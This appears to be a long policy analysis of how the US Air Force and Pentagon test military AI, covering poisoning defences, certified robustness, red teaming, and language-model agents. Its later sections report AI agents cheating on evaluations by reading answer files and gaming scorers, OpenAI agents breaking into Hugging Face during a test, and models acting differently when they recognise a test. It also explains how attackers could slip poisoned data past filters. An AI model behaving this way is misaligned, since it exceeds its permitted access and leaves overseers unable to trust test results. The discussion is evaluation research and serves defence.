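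Finding 5-3 is that researchers do not understand how attacks affect people and AI working together. A person might catch an error that the model cannot, but an enemy can choose errors that look plausible. An enemy could also cause so many false alarms that crews stop responding to real ones. In the Mars landing experiment, people often accepted wrong recommendations that were not even designed to deceive them.

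### Sanitising data and reporting uncertainty

In Conclusion 5-1, the committee names data sanitisation, quantified uncertainty and certified robustness as promising areas of research. It uses "data sanitisation" to mean removing or obscuring sensitive information so that an enemy can't recover it from the model. Removing too much, however, makes the training data less useful. The committee also mentions differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single example has much influence on the result.

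Many security researchers use the same term for a different task, removing poisoned examples. If a dataset of 100,000 recordings contains 250 poisoned ones, a filter that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the rest would remove 225 poisoned recordings and about 1,000 good ones. The remaining 25 would be well below the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, though fewer might be enough to corrupt a sensor's model. An attacker who knew about the filter could supply 2,500 poisoned recordings so that 250 got through. The DAF should therefore judge a filter by how many poisoned examples might remain, and not only by the percentage it removes.

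Quantified uncertainty means that a system reports how uncertain its outputs are, for example with the prediction sets that Roth described to the Army. This helps if an attack lowers the model's confidence, but not if the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, as it may when an enemy activates a backdoor. Conformal prediction also normally assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, and an attacker can deliberately break that assumption. The committee warns that AI models cannot reliably recognise data unlike their training data.

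### Certified robustness

A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. It therefore covers new attacks as well as known ones, if they stay within that limit. It is an exception to the committee's statement in Finding 5-2 that defences built for known attacks do not work on new ones.

Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such a guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to each, using a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The model labels every copy, and the system reports the most common label. If *p* is the probability that a noisy copy gets that label, and *p* is more than one half, the certified radius is:

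*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For *p* = 0.99 it gives 2.326, because 99 per cent of a normal distribution lies below that point. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. The system's answer stays the same for any change smaller than *R*. The formula allows for the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the two labels and lies 2.326 standard deviations from the image. In that case, a change of size *R* can move the image to the boundary, where the two labels are equally likely.

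More noise doesn't always give a larger radius, because it also hides the object the model is meant to recognise. The values of *p* below are invented to illustrate this.

| Noise, σ | Probability of the most common label, *p* | Certified radius, *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

A radius of 1.16 is small for a real image. In a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, it would allow every pixel to change by just under 0.012, or one pixel to change from black to white. A white sticker that covers a black area of 10 by 10 pixels is a change of size 10, more than eight times the certified limit. Turning the camera slightly can also exceed the limit, even though the picture would look almost the same to a person.

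The certificate shows only that an answer is stable. If the model labels 99 per cent of the noisy copies of a missile launch in snow "not a missile", the system will certify the wrong answer. The certificate also does not show that the model is free of backdoors, because a trigger can be larger than the certified radius. It does not cover whether the alarm works or the pilot responds.

Engineers also have to estimate *p* from a limited number of copies, so the estimate is uncertain. As with test launches, they would need 299 matching results for each frame to be 95 per cent confident that *p* is at least 0.99. At 100 frames a second, the sensor would have to run its model 29,900 times a second.

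The National Academies committee acknowledges that certified methods have applied only to restricted cases, have reduced performance and have often needed far too much computing. It sees progress in work by Salman and colleagues on certified defences against patches. These guarantee that a model's answer will not change whatever an attacker does within an area of limited size, which is closer to the threat from a sticker or painted panel. Salman and colleagues used vision transformers, a type of image model that copes well when much of a picture is hidden, and reported better protection with little loss of accuracy. A programme office would still have to decide how large a patch the enemy might use.

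### Red teams and SABER

An AI red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. In Recommendation 4-4, the National Academies committee asks the DAF to set up AI red teaming, test systems against the threats it uncovers and direct investment towards fixes. The committee compares red teams to the pilots who play the enemy in Air Force exercises. It wants the teams to be independent but still part of AI testing, and to assume that an enemy may attack at any stage of a model's life.

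The committee suggests two kinds of exercise. In one, the enemy never enters the DAF's networks and can use only camouflage, concealment and denial. In the other, it tries to break in and then attacks the model. The first is especially useful for the missile-warning sensor because it would test attacks that Finding 5-1 omits. Other teams would work on detecting and countering the attacks. The committee wants this work kept suitably secret because enemy systems may have the same weaknesses. But secrecy could prevent another programme from learning about a flaw in a component it shares.

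A model may still have a backdoor even if a red team fails to find one. The DAF could test a team by giving it some models with planted backdoors and some without. If the team found all of ten planted backdoors, the DAF could be 95 per cent confident that it would find at least 74 per cent of backdoors of the same kind. The DAF would also need to count how often the team wrongly reported backdoors in the clean models.

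Testers already have some authority for this work. The committee cites a January 2023 directive requiring DOT&E to evaluate autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and mentions a CDAO handbook on red teaming. But testers still lacked skills and tools in 2025, when DARPA began looking for contractors for SABER. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the programme, said on DARPA's website that there was no well-developed capability for assessing AI on the battlefield for vulnerabilities.

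SABER is meant to fill that gap. In its solicitation, DARPA asks for a red team and a framework that operational testers can use to assess how attacks on AI affect a mission. The programme covers ground and air vehicles. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* reported that it would focus on autonomous systems close to fielding. DARPA told bidders that several contractor teams would together form the red team, while another would provide details of the vehicles for planned exercises. These documents describe DARPA's plans and do not show whether the red team can find weaknesses that ordinary testers miss.

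Testers also have a better shared vocabulary than they did in 2023. The committee expected attacks to develop quickly at first and consistent classifications to follow. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved the first edition of its classification of attacks and defences in January 2024 and a new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. Common terms make it easier for two red teams to compare results, but a programme office can't use them to determine which attacks would work against its own system.

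### Research and zero-trust security

The committee's Recommendation 5-1 asks the DAF to fund research into the trade-off between resistance to attack and performance in operational conditions. The research should cover known and new attacks, and ways to keep a system working during an attack, including direct human intervention. For the sensor, this would mean measuring the figures invented above, such as how many disguised and ordinary launches each model detects. Measurement was still an open problem when the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) announced an April meeting, requested by the National Science Foundation, to identify research priorities and examine ways to measure AI security.

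The committee also mentions "battle reserve" models, without explaining how they would work. The DAF could presumably keep some models out of everyday use so that an enemy could not study them before a war. But operators would have less experience with those models, and testers would have fewer records from the field.

Recommendation 5-2 is that the DAF should apply the Pentagon's Zero Trust Strategy to all its AI-enabled systems. Under zero trust, a network repeatedly checks the identity of every person, device and program, including those already inside it, and gives each only the permissions it needs. In 2023 the Pentagon was applying the strategy only to its enterprise systems.

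For the missile-warning sensor, a labeller might be able to add labels but not change the model's weights. The aircraft would accept only a model approved by the test team. The DAF would keep training and test data on separate parts of the network, so that an intruder who reached one could not easily reach the other.

The committee is too optimistic in claiming that zero trust, if properly implemented, covers "much, if not all, of the AI attack surface" (the points where an attacker could get in or influence the system). Identity checks can confirm that a recording came from a particular camera, but not that the scene it recorded wasn't staged to deceive the system. A model confirmed to come from an approved contractor may still have been trained on corrupted public data. The committee partly recognises this when it notes that open training data may lie outside the area that zero trust protects.

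Zero trust may also slow retraining. The committee points out that separating operational networks from training data makes it harder to update models in near real time. A forward base that needs to update a model for snow would have to send its recordings across that barrier and bring the new model back, with checks each way. Without a connection, it might be unable to complete those checks.

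## Language models and AI agents

Most of the committee's advice suits models like the missile-warning sensor's, which does one job and stays the same until somebody installs a new version. Chapter 6 of the Air Force report, the National Academies' *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023), covers the kinds of AI the committee expected next. According to the National Academies, the committee finished gathering evidence in early 2023, so it was writing about large language models only months after the release of ChatGPT.

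### What the committee foresaw

In Recommendation 6-1, the committee asks the DAF to focus on six areas that may help it detect and reduce AI corruption: trustworthy AI, foundation models, informed machine learning, data generators, game-playing AI and basic theory. In Recommendation 6-2, it asks the DAF to invest in developing and testing trustworthy AI-enabled systems, so that crews can have the same justified confidence in them as in other weapons.

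A foundation model is a very large neural network that developers train on general data and then adapt to many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. During training, developers hide part of each example and adjust the model until it predicts the missing part well, so nobody has to label the data. The committee suggested that the Air Force start by using these models for jobs such as translating, identifying speakers and summarising intelligence reports.

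The National Academies expected an application built on a tested foundation model to need less testing than one built from scratch. But all the applications built on that model may share its faults. When an application fails, testers may not know whether the cause is the foundation model, the adaptation or the way the two interact.

The committee found that large language models "hallucinate", producing nonsense or contradicting their input (Finding 6-2). The harm depends on the task, and the committee knew of no metrics for assessing that harm across applications. It also noted that most large foundation models handled one kind of data, usually language, while Air Force tasks may combine several sensors (Finding 6-3). Commercial models have since added images and audio, but testers would still need separate evidence of how they perform on infrared or radar data.

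Finding 6-4 concerns informed machine learning, in which engineers build known laws, such as those of physics, into a model. These models can be smaller and need less data, and engineers can check some of their limits mathematically. For the missile-warning sensor, engineers might build in the rate at which exhaust heat fades with distance in clear air. Testers would then need fewer flights at different ranges, but the model might misjudge distances in haze. The committee therefore wants operational testers to check that the built-in assumptions hold in the field.

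Recommendation 6-3 is to assess whether AI data generators can help with testing. A generator could add thousands of launches over snow to the sensor's test data. However, generators tend to produce typical examples, and testers often need rare ones. A realistic-looking image can also be wrong, so the DAF would have to test the generator before relying on its output.

The committee discussed autonomous agents mainly in terms of game-playing AI, such as AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II at grandmaster level. In Finding 6-5, the committee predicted that this technology will make human-machine teams more complex and harder to test. It also saw promise in methods that calculate which situations lead to failure. For example, a drone that is descending at 40 metres a second and can slow by 10 metres a second every second needs 80 metres to stop. Safety software can take control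 before the drone reaches that height, and testers can check this rule without examining every decision the AI might make.

The agents the military is now adopting are largely language models connected to other software. No similar formula can identify a misleading summary of an intelligence report.

### Why a language model has no single task to test

A contract for the sensor can specify a detection rate because its model performs only one task. But a language model may draft memos, summarise reports and convert map coordinates, with different accuracy on each. It might, for example, get 98 per cent of drafts, 95 per cent of summaries and 70 per cent of coordinates right.

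| | Drafts | Summaries | Coordinates | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an office's requests | 80% | 15% | 5% | 96% |
| Share of a targeting team's requests | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% |

Both overall figures are correct, but the office's figure would badly mislead the targeting team. Correctness is also harder to define for summaries than for the sensor, because two good summaries of the same report may not share a sentence.

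The harm from a language model's error depends on how people use its output. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's summaries contain an invented detail. A clerk who checks one summary against the original loses a few minutes. A staff that uses the model to summarise 200 reports overnight has an 87 per cent chance of receiving at least one invented detail (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), and an invented location could end up on a target list.

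### What the US military uses now

Most personnel can access these models through GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon unveiled in December 2025 for more than three million military members, civilian staff and contractors. The platform initially offered Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok on 31 August 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

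Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly, from a total of almost 1.7 million users in July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*) to more than 2 million in one week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Users had also built more than 100,000 custom AI agents by July (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

Much of the work is administrative. ChatGPT Mil is for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and paperwork, such as travel forms. Officials have also used GenAI.mil to draft reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). For more sensitive work, the department signed agreements in May with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks (ExecutiveGov, *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*).

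Agents are also moving closer to combat. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The department said that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself. The contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, which is led by former military and intelligence personnel.

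### What testing the Pentagon has disclosed

The Pentagon approved ChatGPT Mil after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). The models on GenAI.mil have cleared Impact Level 5, which means the department accepts the cloud service for sensitive unclassified data. This approval concerns data protection and does not show how often the models' answers are right.

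For Agent Network, the Department of War promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but gave no results. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), a defence intelligence security official outside the programme described the enthusiasm for agents but said tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge.

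Some units have published time savings. One agent cut a cyber task in the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A commander judging that result would also need to know how many mistakes the agent made and how long people spent correcting them.

Army Cyber Command staff train AI agents for particular jobs and first run them in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. People check the agents' work daily, and the command plans to give agents more freedom as they demonstrate their abilities. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that all the work still had a human in the loop and that no agent had yet strayed, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use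 of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). That is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents performed and what counted as straying.

The Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, said a related monitoring platform detects malicious activity about 90 per cent of the time. Its usefulness depends on how often it raises false alarms. If one event in 10,000 is malicious and the platform wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, more than 99 per cent of its alerts will be false.

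Testers have little specific guidance. The Pentagon's binding manual on AI testing excludes generative AI, and the methods and tools for assessing AI are still emerging, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

### Eight assumptions behind established tests

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing test methods can support the Pentagon's promises. The researchers treat an agent as a model plus the software that gives it memory, tools and a control loop, so it can take many steps towards a goal. A test therefore has to cover the whole chain of steps, which they call a trajectory. An agent that gets each of 100 independent steps right 99 per cent of the time completes all 100 correctly only 37 per cent of the time.

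The team screened 26 documents, mainly from US, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 test and evaluation practices. They counted a practice only if the document described what the practice examines, when, and against what criterion. They found that the methods rely on eight assumptions about the system under test, which fall into four clusters. They then identified ten claims that testers would need to support to restore confidence in three of the clusters.

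| Cluster | What established methods assume | Claims that testers would need to support |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes that testers can sample | The agent has a defined role and context |
| | Testers know the inputs in advance | Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks acceptable |
| | The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen |
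| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Testers can tell a real change from normal variation |
| | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | They can find the cause and judge whether the change is justified |
| | The objective stays the same | Corrections reach all the affected memory in time |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict how they behave together | Testers re-establish confidence in the whole assembly |
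| | | They can observe and test the messages between agents |
| | | They can trace failures and their spread |
| | | They can detect new capabilities or goals that emerge from the group |
| Supervisability | A human can understand the system and stop it in time | Not assessed |

Richard and colleagues conclude that agents weaken all eight assumptions. The test results may be accurate, but the argument that connects them to behaviour in the field no longer holds. Four of their five imaginary scenarios show how this could happen:

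- **Force allocation.** An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit and, separately, moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before it begins. A tester who treats both as "unit reassignments" may examine only the harmless one.
- **Coalition operations.** Another country's system joins the network after certification, so testers have examined a network that no longer exists.
- **Campaign planning.** Separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan works by itself, but they assume different timetables.
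- **Coordination between command levels.** An agent changes its priorities. It may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and its output would look the same.

Evidence from outside the military suggests that models can behave differently together than they do alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, although each model alone complied with less than 3 per cent of such requests.

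### A picture passed from watch to watch

In the remaining scenario, an agent maintains a shared picture of the vessels around a naval task group. It combines radar, aerial surveillance, sonar and allied reports, decides which source to query next, and passes the picture on to each new watch. The figures below are invented to show where evidence is lacking.

Testers run the agent through 300 simulated four-hour watches, starting each with an empty memory, and it makes no serious errors. This gives them 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of such watches would be free of serious errors. The navy then claims that the agent can maintain a reliable picture throughout a ten-day patrol.

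During the first real watch, the agent receives a faint radar echo and infers that it comes from a fishing boat. It stores this alongside direct observations without labeling it as an inference. When the next watch begins, the picture appears complete, so the agent does not ask a patrol aircraft to look. The new officer sees a fishing boat on the screen, but the vessel could be a warship.

The test evidence no longer supports the navy's claim after the first handover, because all 300 tests began with an empty memory and the second watch is using an agent whose memory contains an unchecked inference. If the agent stores 20 inferences a watch, 2 per cent of them are wrong and nobody removes the errors, its memory will contain about 24 false entries after ten days. A rule that requires retesting after each update would not apply, because the software version has not changed.

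The navy would use the agent to carry the picture between watches, so erasing its memory at every handover would defeat that purpose, even though it would make the fielded agent more like the tested one. Testers could instead simulate whole patrols and count each as one trial. They would need 59 patrols without a serious error, or 590 simulated days, to be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of patrols would succeed.

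A narrower claim would be easier to support. For example, the navy could require the agent to label every inference and to seek a new observation before using any inference more than four hours old. Software could check on every watch that the agent followed this rule. The rule would keep old inferences from being mistaken for observations, though it would not prove that the picture was right.

Richard and colleagues also suggest keeping a copy of the agent in its certified state and giving it a sample of the live inputs. If its answers increasingly differed from the fielded agent's, this would show that accumulated memory was changing the results. They propose giving test evidence an expiry date and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty, so that officials must keep deciding whether the agent should stay in service.

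### The limits of a document review

Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from the properties of agents and from written descriptions of test methods, many of which predate agents, without testing any agents. Their scenarios show how the reasoning behind a test can fail, but not how often it does. The number 240 is a count of the practices in the documents and doesn't measure how many testers use them or how well they work.

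The review covers only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. Experienced testers may also have unwritten methods. The researchers interviewed about a dozen experts, but chose them through personal contacts. Many of the remedies come from preprints or other industries, and nobody has validated them in military command and control.

Whether an agent weakens all eight assumptions also depends on its design. Several of the assumptions would still largely hold for an agent that fills in travel forms, uses a fixed set of tools and keeps no memory between jobs.

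The largest omission concerns whether commanders can supervise AI agents. The Pentagon's main assurance about Agent Network is that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Richard and colleagues explain why this may be difficult when agents work quickly and approval becomes routine, but their review does not include the experiments with human participants needed to assess it.

### When a supplier changes the model

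A squadron knows when a contractor installs a new sensor model on its aircraft, but users of a hosted language model may not notice when it changes. The model runs on computers that a supplier or cloud company controls, and its name and screen may look the same after an update. The Pentagon has already announced that ChatGPT Mil will gain features over time.

The president's June 2026 memo bars companies from changing models in military use without approval. To apply that rule, officials must decide what counts as a change. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour can change with its instructions, tools, operating rules or memory, even if the model's weights stay the same. Testers would need a record of all of these for every result.

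They could also give the model a fixed set of questions every day. If it normally gets 95 per cent of 500 questions right, they would expect about 25 errors and seldom more than 35. A fall to 90 per cent would produce about 50 errors, which would be easy to notice. The check would miss faults in tasks that the questions did not cover. GenAI.mil has more than 100,000 custom agents, so an update that harmed only 1 per cent of them would harm more than 1,000.

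A dispute can also force a sudden change of supplier. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In late August, a federal judge ruled that these actions were "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reported. Any system that relied on Anthropic's Claude would have needed another model, and Claude's test results would not have shown how well the replacement worked.

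### Models that exploit or recognise a test

An agent can get a high score without doing the task. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported this problem in its June 2026 post on the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's result ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

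An agent's score can depend on how testers treat cheating. As a simplified example, suppose an agent must find missile launchers in 200 simulated scenes. It finds them without cheating in 120, fails in 30, and in the other 50 reads a file that contains the answers. Its score is 60 per cent if testers count cheating as failure, 80 per cent if they exclude those 50 scenes and 85 per cent if they count only the final answers. Testers cannot tell from any of these figures how often the agent would have succeeded in those 50 scenes without the file.

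Testers need to inspect an agent's actions as well as its answers. They can use another model to judge long records, but they need to test that judge too. In one experiment cited by Richard and colleagues, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

Cheating can also put systems outside the test at risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Military testers would need to isolate an agent from real networks and from the scoring software.

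A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Military exercise messages often contain the word "exercise", and the reports in a simulated battle may be implausibly tidy. An agent might request permission before every risky action in such a test but not in real operations. Testers could remove obvious clues, use recorded message traffic and compare how often the agent requests permission in exercises and in real operations. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the exercise results, although differences between the situations might also explain it.

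### Which parts of the 2023 advice still apply

The committee advised testing continuously, involving users early, setting up independent red teams and measuring how people and machines work together. This advice still applies because none of it requires the model to have only one task. The committee's warnings about shared faults and the difficulty of locating their cause are more relevant now that many applications use the same few models.

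Other parts of the advice need changing. Withheld test data are still useful, but a language model may have seen public test questions during training, so the DAF would have to write new ones and keep them private. A "mini-OT" after each substantive update is sensible for a sensor, but an agent would also need one when its memory, tools or behaviour had changed enough, even without an update. The cycle of collecting field data and retraining works only if the DAF can retrain the model. With a hosted model, it may only be able to change the instructions, restrict the tools or find another supplier.

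The committee hopes that later versions and new applications will need less testing, but this depends most heavily on the model being narrow and stable. Earlier results can save testers work if they know what has changed and which tasks the change affects, and with a hosted agent they may not know either.

A programme can still use some of the older test methods if it makes an agent more like the missile-warning sensor, with one task, a fixed version, a short list of tools and no memory between jobs. These restrictions would do little harm to an agent that fills in travel forms, but they would prevent the naval agent from carrying its picture of the situation from one watch to the next.

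## Workforce, data, infrastructure and authority

Any military AI programme needs usable data, computers and ranges for testing, and people who know how to test AI. It also needs someone with the authority to make separate organisations cooperate. In chapter 4 of the Air Force report, the National Academies committee describes shortages of all of these in 2023 and asks the Department of the Air Force to fix them.

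### People and test culture

Several speakers told the committee that the DAF had no baseline of its people's AI skills, let alone their experience of testing AI. Without one, a team preparing to test a new missile-warning model might not know that someone at another base had already tested an infrared detector. In Recommendation 4-7, the committee asks the DAF to measure the skills it has, train people in tiers, move those with the right expertise into testing and consider placing some of them in operational units.

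The committee would start with a survey modelled on a 2019 online assessment in which Air Force personnel checked their own knowledge of programming languages. It admits the survey would be imperfect but thinks it is the quickest way to get a baseline. Programming skill is weak evidence that someone can design a test. A good programmer may not notice that 300 launches from ten flights are much less informative than 300 independent ones.

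Training would have three tiers: online courses in basic digital skills, more demanding courses for practitioners and middle managers, and in-depth training for experts. For the sensor, a manager might learn what a detection rate with 95 per cent confidence means, and an expert would learn how to search for the model's worst failures. The National Academies committee compares this to legal education, where every lawyer learns a common core, then specialises and keeps studying.

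Under Recommendation 4-6, the Air Force Test Center would be responsible for core training in AI testing. Few people in the Department of the Air Force could teach it, so the committee wants outside research centres to run the courses. It expects better results from a curriculum written by AI specialists than from relying mainly on retraining existing testers, although it accepts in a footnote that combining the two could work. Combining them seems safer for the sensor, because an AI specialist may know nothing about flight safety or how crews react to alarms.

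The same recommendation calls for tracking people with these skills throughout their careers. If the DAF trained 100 AI testers and only half took another AI testing job after each three-year posting, 50 would remain after three years and 25 after six. The committee would give AI testers their own personnel codes so managers can find them and keep them in related work. It also points to a 2018 law that allows early temporary promotion for officers in fields with a critical shortage.

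Even so, the committee doesn't expect the DAF to build this workforce fast enough to meet demand over the following five years. In the short term, the committee proposes moving people with relevant skills into testing and training volunteers from the test community. Each move leaves a gap elsewhere, perhaps on a team that builds or monitors models.

Placing testers in operational units would help with the sensor's snow problem, since a tester at the base could examine a missed launch within hours. Test pilots already rotate between test and operational squadrons, so some would need only extra training in AI. However, a tester who works for the squadron's commander may find it hard to reject an update the commander wants urgently.

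The National Academies committee also wants the DAF to combine the best of its existing test culture with a "more risk-tolerant, agile, and adaptive mindset". It warns that leaders who rush this change could irreversibly harm a culture with a long record of success, but it gives no specific method for making the change. For the missile-warning sensor, tolerating more risk could mean accepting more missed missiles.

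According to the National Academies record, speakers at the Army workshop also discussed recruitment. Conrad Tucker said the Pentagon had trouble attracting talented students, who were reluctant to work on the government's longer timescales and could advance faster in industry. Aaron Luttman thought existing rules might burden some researchers at the national laboratories. Benjamin Harvey recalled that fitting one model into existing software at the National Security Agency took machine learning engineers, data scientists, interface developers and application managers, among others. These are personal impressions without figures, but Harvey's list suggests that hiring only data scientists would leave much of the work undone.

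### Usable data

The National Academies committee writes that the DAF collects huge amounts of data but seldom stores it in a form that AI developers and testers can readily use. In Recommendation 4-5, the committee asks the department to update its strategy to treat data as a "first-class citizen" and to set measurable goals. The plans would cover computing and storage, much wider data collection and curation, data simulators, and designs adapted from private industry.

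Poor data can stop a test even when snow recordings exist. If nobody noted the sun's angle, for example, testers can't tell whether low sun caused the misses.

Wrong labels also distort the results. Suppose 2 per cent of the "missile" and "not a missile" labels in the test data are wrong, independently of the sensor's own errors. A sensor that is 99 per cent accurate would appear only about 97 per cent accurate (0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02). The programme might reject a good sensor or spend weeks looking for a sensor fault that does not exist. In its account of autonomous vehicles, the National Academies committee lists trained labellers, who learn both the labelling tools and the data, as a key part of the system.

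Ownership of data can be as important as its quality. If the DAF buys only a finished sensor, the contractor may keep the training recordings. Testers then can't check whether any of the recordings show snow, and the DAF can't give the recordings to another company for retraining. The committee wants standard contract options for machine-readable data, intellectual property and licences, so that each programme office doesn't have to write its own. A company is likely to charge more for data it could use in other products, so the DAF would have to decide which data are worth buying.

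### Harnesses, twins and ranges

A test harness is software that feeds test data to a model, records the outputs and scores them in the same way each time. It could run the sensor's model on thousands of recordings overnight. Without a shared harness, one team might count an alarm three seconds after launch as a detection while another counts it as a miss. The two teams would then give the same model behaviour different scores.

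A digital twin imitates a particular physical system closely enough to predict how it will behave. The sensor's twin might include its processor, camera and mounting, so that engineers could find out before any flight whether a larger model delays the alarm. The twin is only useful if its predictions match real flights, so testers have to keep checking it.

A live-virtual-constructive range combines real people using real equipment (live), real people using simulators (virtual), and simulated forces controlled by software (constructive). For example, a crew could fly a real aircraft over Florida with a wingman in a simulator, while software controls the enemy's missile launchers. The range would have to insert each simulated missile into the video from the aircraft's camera. This would test the model and the crew's reaction, but not whether the camera can detect a real exhaust plume.

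The DAF already had access to some of this in 2023. The table lists what the National Academies committee described and what a missile-warning programme would probably still have needed.

| Resource | What it offered in 2023 | What the sensor programme would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Simulation Environment | A detailed, government-owned simulation, built to test fifth-generation aircraft and expanding to other tests | Accurate models of its own sensor and of missile exhaust |
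| CDAO test tools | Test harnesses, other software for testing models, bulk purchasing agreements and sample test plans | Infrared recordings that represent its mission |
| Eglin proving ground | A team, set up in 2022, to judge whether commercial technology suits the Air Force and then write an AI test plan | Test flights and the money to pay for them |

The proving ground was still working out its first uses. Eglin's customers also pay for their tests, and the commander of the 96th Operations Group pointed out that this funding is too slow for urgent AI work. A squadron that discovers the snow problem in December may not have money for new tests until the next budget.

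### Investment without a cost estimate

The National Academies committee calls for much greater spending on AI testing but does not estimate how much the DAF needs. In a footnote, it describes a CDAO study of whether the Pentagon had the resources to test AI adequately. The study's main conclusion was that no evidence-based analysis linked gaps in test infrastructure to demand (programmes with AI) or to supply (existing facilities).

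The same facility can be too small or underused, depending on demand. Suppose a simulator offers 2,000 hours a year and each AI programme needs 300. Twelve programmes would need 3,600 hours, so the DAF would have good reason to build a second simulator. If only five of them reached testing that year, they would need 1,500 hours, and one simulator would be enough.

In chapter 4, the committee asks the DAF to "initiate" a comprehensive analysis of the resources it needs, but in the National Academies summary it asks the department to "update" its analysis, which implies that one already existed. Either way, the committee wanted money committed in the near term, before anybody had matched facilities to programmes. NVIDIA's influence on the report is another reason to get independent figures before buying large amounts of computing.

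It is reasonable to argue against waiting, because large facilities take years to build and programme offices may not ask for tests that no facility can provide, so a count of current requests would underestimate the need. The committee also says that leaders commonly underestimate the cost of digital modernisation. As a compromise, the DAF could fund shared harnesses, storage and data standards early, since almost any AI programme could use them, and delay large simulators until it has counted the programmes that need them.

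### The case for a single champion

Retesting the missile-warning sensor involves organisations that report to different commanders. Air Force Materiel Command runs the Air Force Test Center, Air Combat Command runs the Warfare Center, and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center answers to the chief of staff. To collect test data in snow, a programme office has to pay for recording equipment, a squadron has to spare flights, and the test organisations have to share what they learn. The National Academies committee found that nobody below the secretary and the two service chiefs had enough authority to make the necessary changes across the department (Finding 4-1).

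In Recommendation 4-1, the committee asks the Department of the Air Force (DAF) to appoint a general or senior civilian executive as "AI testing and evaluation champion", with expertise in both AI and testing and the authority and money to act. The champion would set out who is responsible for what, oversee training and red teams, create a procedure for urgent model updates, and make it an early priority to determine how much testing is enough. In 2022 the DAF had made the commander of the 96th Operations Group its chief of AI test and operations as a second job. The committee welcomed this but thought the post had too little authority.

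May Casterline, the committee's co-chair, told Federal News Network that the work affects so many parts of the department that it needs one person with the "responsibilities, authorities and liabilities" to make testing more rigorous. This is the best argument for a champion, because when several organisations share a task, each can assume another is doing it.

The committee cites as a precedent a 2015 National Academies study of Air Force experimentation, which also recommended a single leader. General Mark Welsh, then chief of staff, gave the job to General Ellen Pawlikowski, the head of Air Force Materiel Command. She set up a planning and experimentation group that reported to her, and a new council reported to Welsh. According to the committee, the group was still encouraging innovation years later, including work on the next generation of fighter aircraft.

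The precedent is weaker than the committee suggests. Welsh chartered both bodies before the study had finished, so the final report can't have been the only cause. Pawlikowski already ran a major command with its own staff and budget, which an AI champion might not have. The committee also doesn't compare the results with what the Air Force might have achieved under a different arrangement.

A single post has drawbacks too. Generals usually change jobs every few years, while the committee expects a new test culture to take more than five years to develop. If every difficult decision goes to one office, that office can delay the updates it is meant to speed up. The champion also has a conflict of interest if judged on how quickly the DAF adopts AI while directing the red teams that look for reasons to stop it.

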